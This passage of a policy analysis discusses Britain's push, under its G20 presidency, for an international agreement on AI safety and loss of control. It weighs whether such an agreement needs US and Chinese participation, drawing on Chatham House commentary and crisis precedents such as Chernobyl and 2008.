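Most governments could accept these broad aims, and the announcement contains no threshold, penalty or limit on self-improvement. The plan to have outside experts check developers could become the core of an agreement with verification, if countries agreed on who the experts were and what they could see. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help those in the testing network that have little access to new models.

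He had domestic reasons to act as well. A cyberattack had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The timetable is a problem. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, the intervening year would bring as much progress as two years used to:

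12 months × 2 = 24 months

A compact based on what models can do today could be badly out of date by the time leaders sign it. Governments could avoid this by defining thresholds by ability and letting technical bodies update the tests, much as the EU allows in its code of practice.

### Whether an agreement needs the US and China

The G20 includes both the US and China, which makes it a better forum than the Paris meeting for binding the most important AI developers. But it works by consensus, so either country can block a text or insist on weakening it. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a December commentary for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control, but needs US and Chinese support.

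The argument for this view is that an agreement without the US can improve how other countries test models and respond to accidents, but cannot restrain OpenAI or Anthropic inside their own laboratories. If it also leaves out China, American companies can argue that restraint would give China the lead. A declaration by the other countries may even do some harm if it lets governments look active while the main danger continues.

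Persuading the US and China will be hard. In the Chatham House study *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that the US has no incentive to accept international limits because it can regulate its companies at home whenever it likes, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's inner workings and training. The recall of Fable 5 three months later supported their point about the US, which used its power over Anthropic without consulting any ally.

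They propose preparing for a crisis that would change these calculations. They point to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to new international safety rules, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to tougher requirements for banks. They argue that governments respond best when institutions and expertise already exist, so they want countries to draft treaties that others can adopt quickly, with red lines agreed in advance. They also recommend giving institutes such as AISI a formal role in a crisis, with conditions set beforehand for when it begins, and setting up private channels between governments like the Cold War hotlines.

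This is a good argument for drafting early, because officials in a crisis have little time to negotiate definitions, but a weaker one for going ahead without the superpowers. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but through an international agency to which both the US and the Soviet Union already belonged. In 2008 the American president called G20 leaders to Washington. In both cases the crisis changed what the most powerful countries were willing to accept, but did not allow others to manage without them.

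The two positions are therefore closer than they look, and Krasodomski contributed to both publications. They differ mainly on whether to bring in the United States and China before writing the text, or to write it first so that it is ready when those governments want it.

A crisis could also make cooperation harder. Washington cited security both when it cut off foreigners in June and when it delayed British tests in September. After a much worse incident, it might restrict its models further and share less about them. The break-ins of July 2026 were a mild test of the theory. Within about two months they had helped produce a joint call from 20 countries and a Security Council debate, but the American position had not changed.

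The content of a prepared text matters as much as having one. A draft that required foreign inspectors to examine Chinese models from the inside would probably fail even after a disaster, and American companies would resist it too. Rules for reporting accidents require much less, and the signatories in Paris have already agreed to work on them. The most promising way to verify compliance with limits on training is to check the chips without revealing the model, once the tools for doing so are ready.
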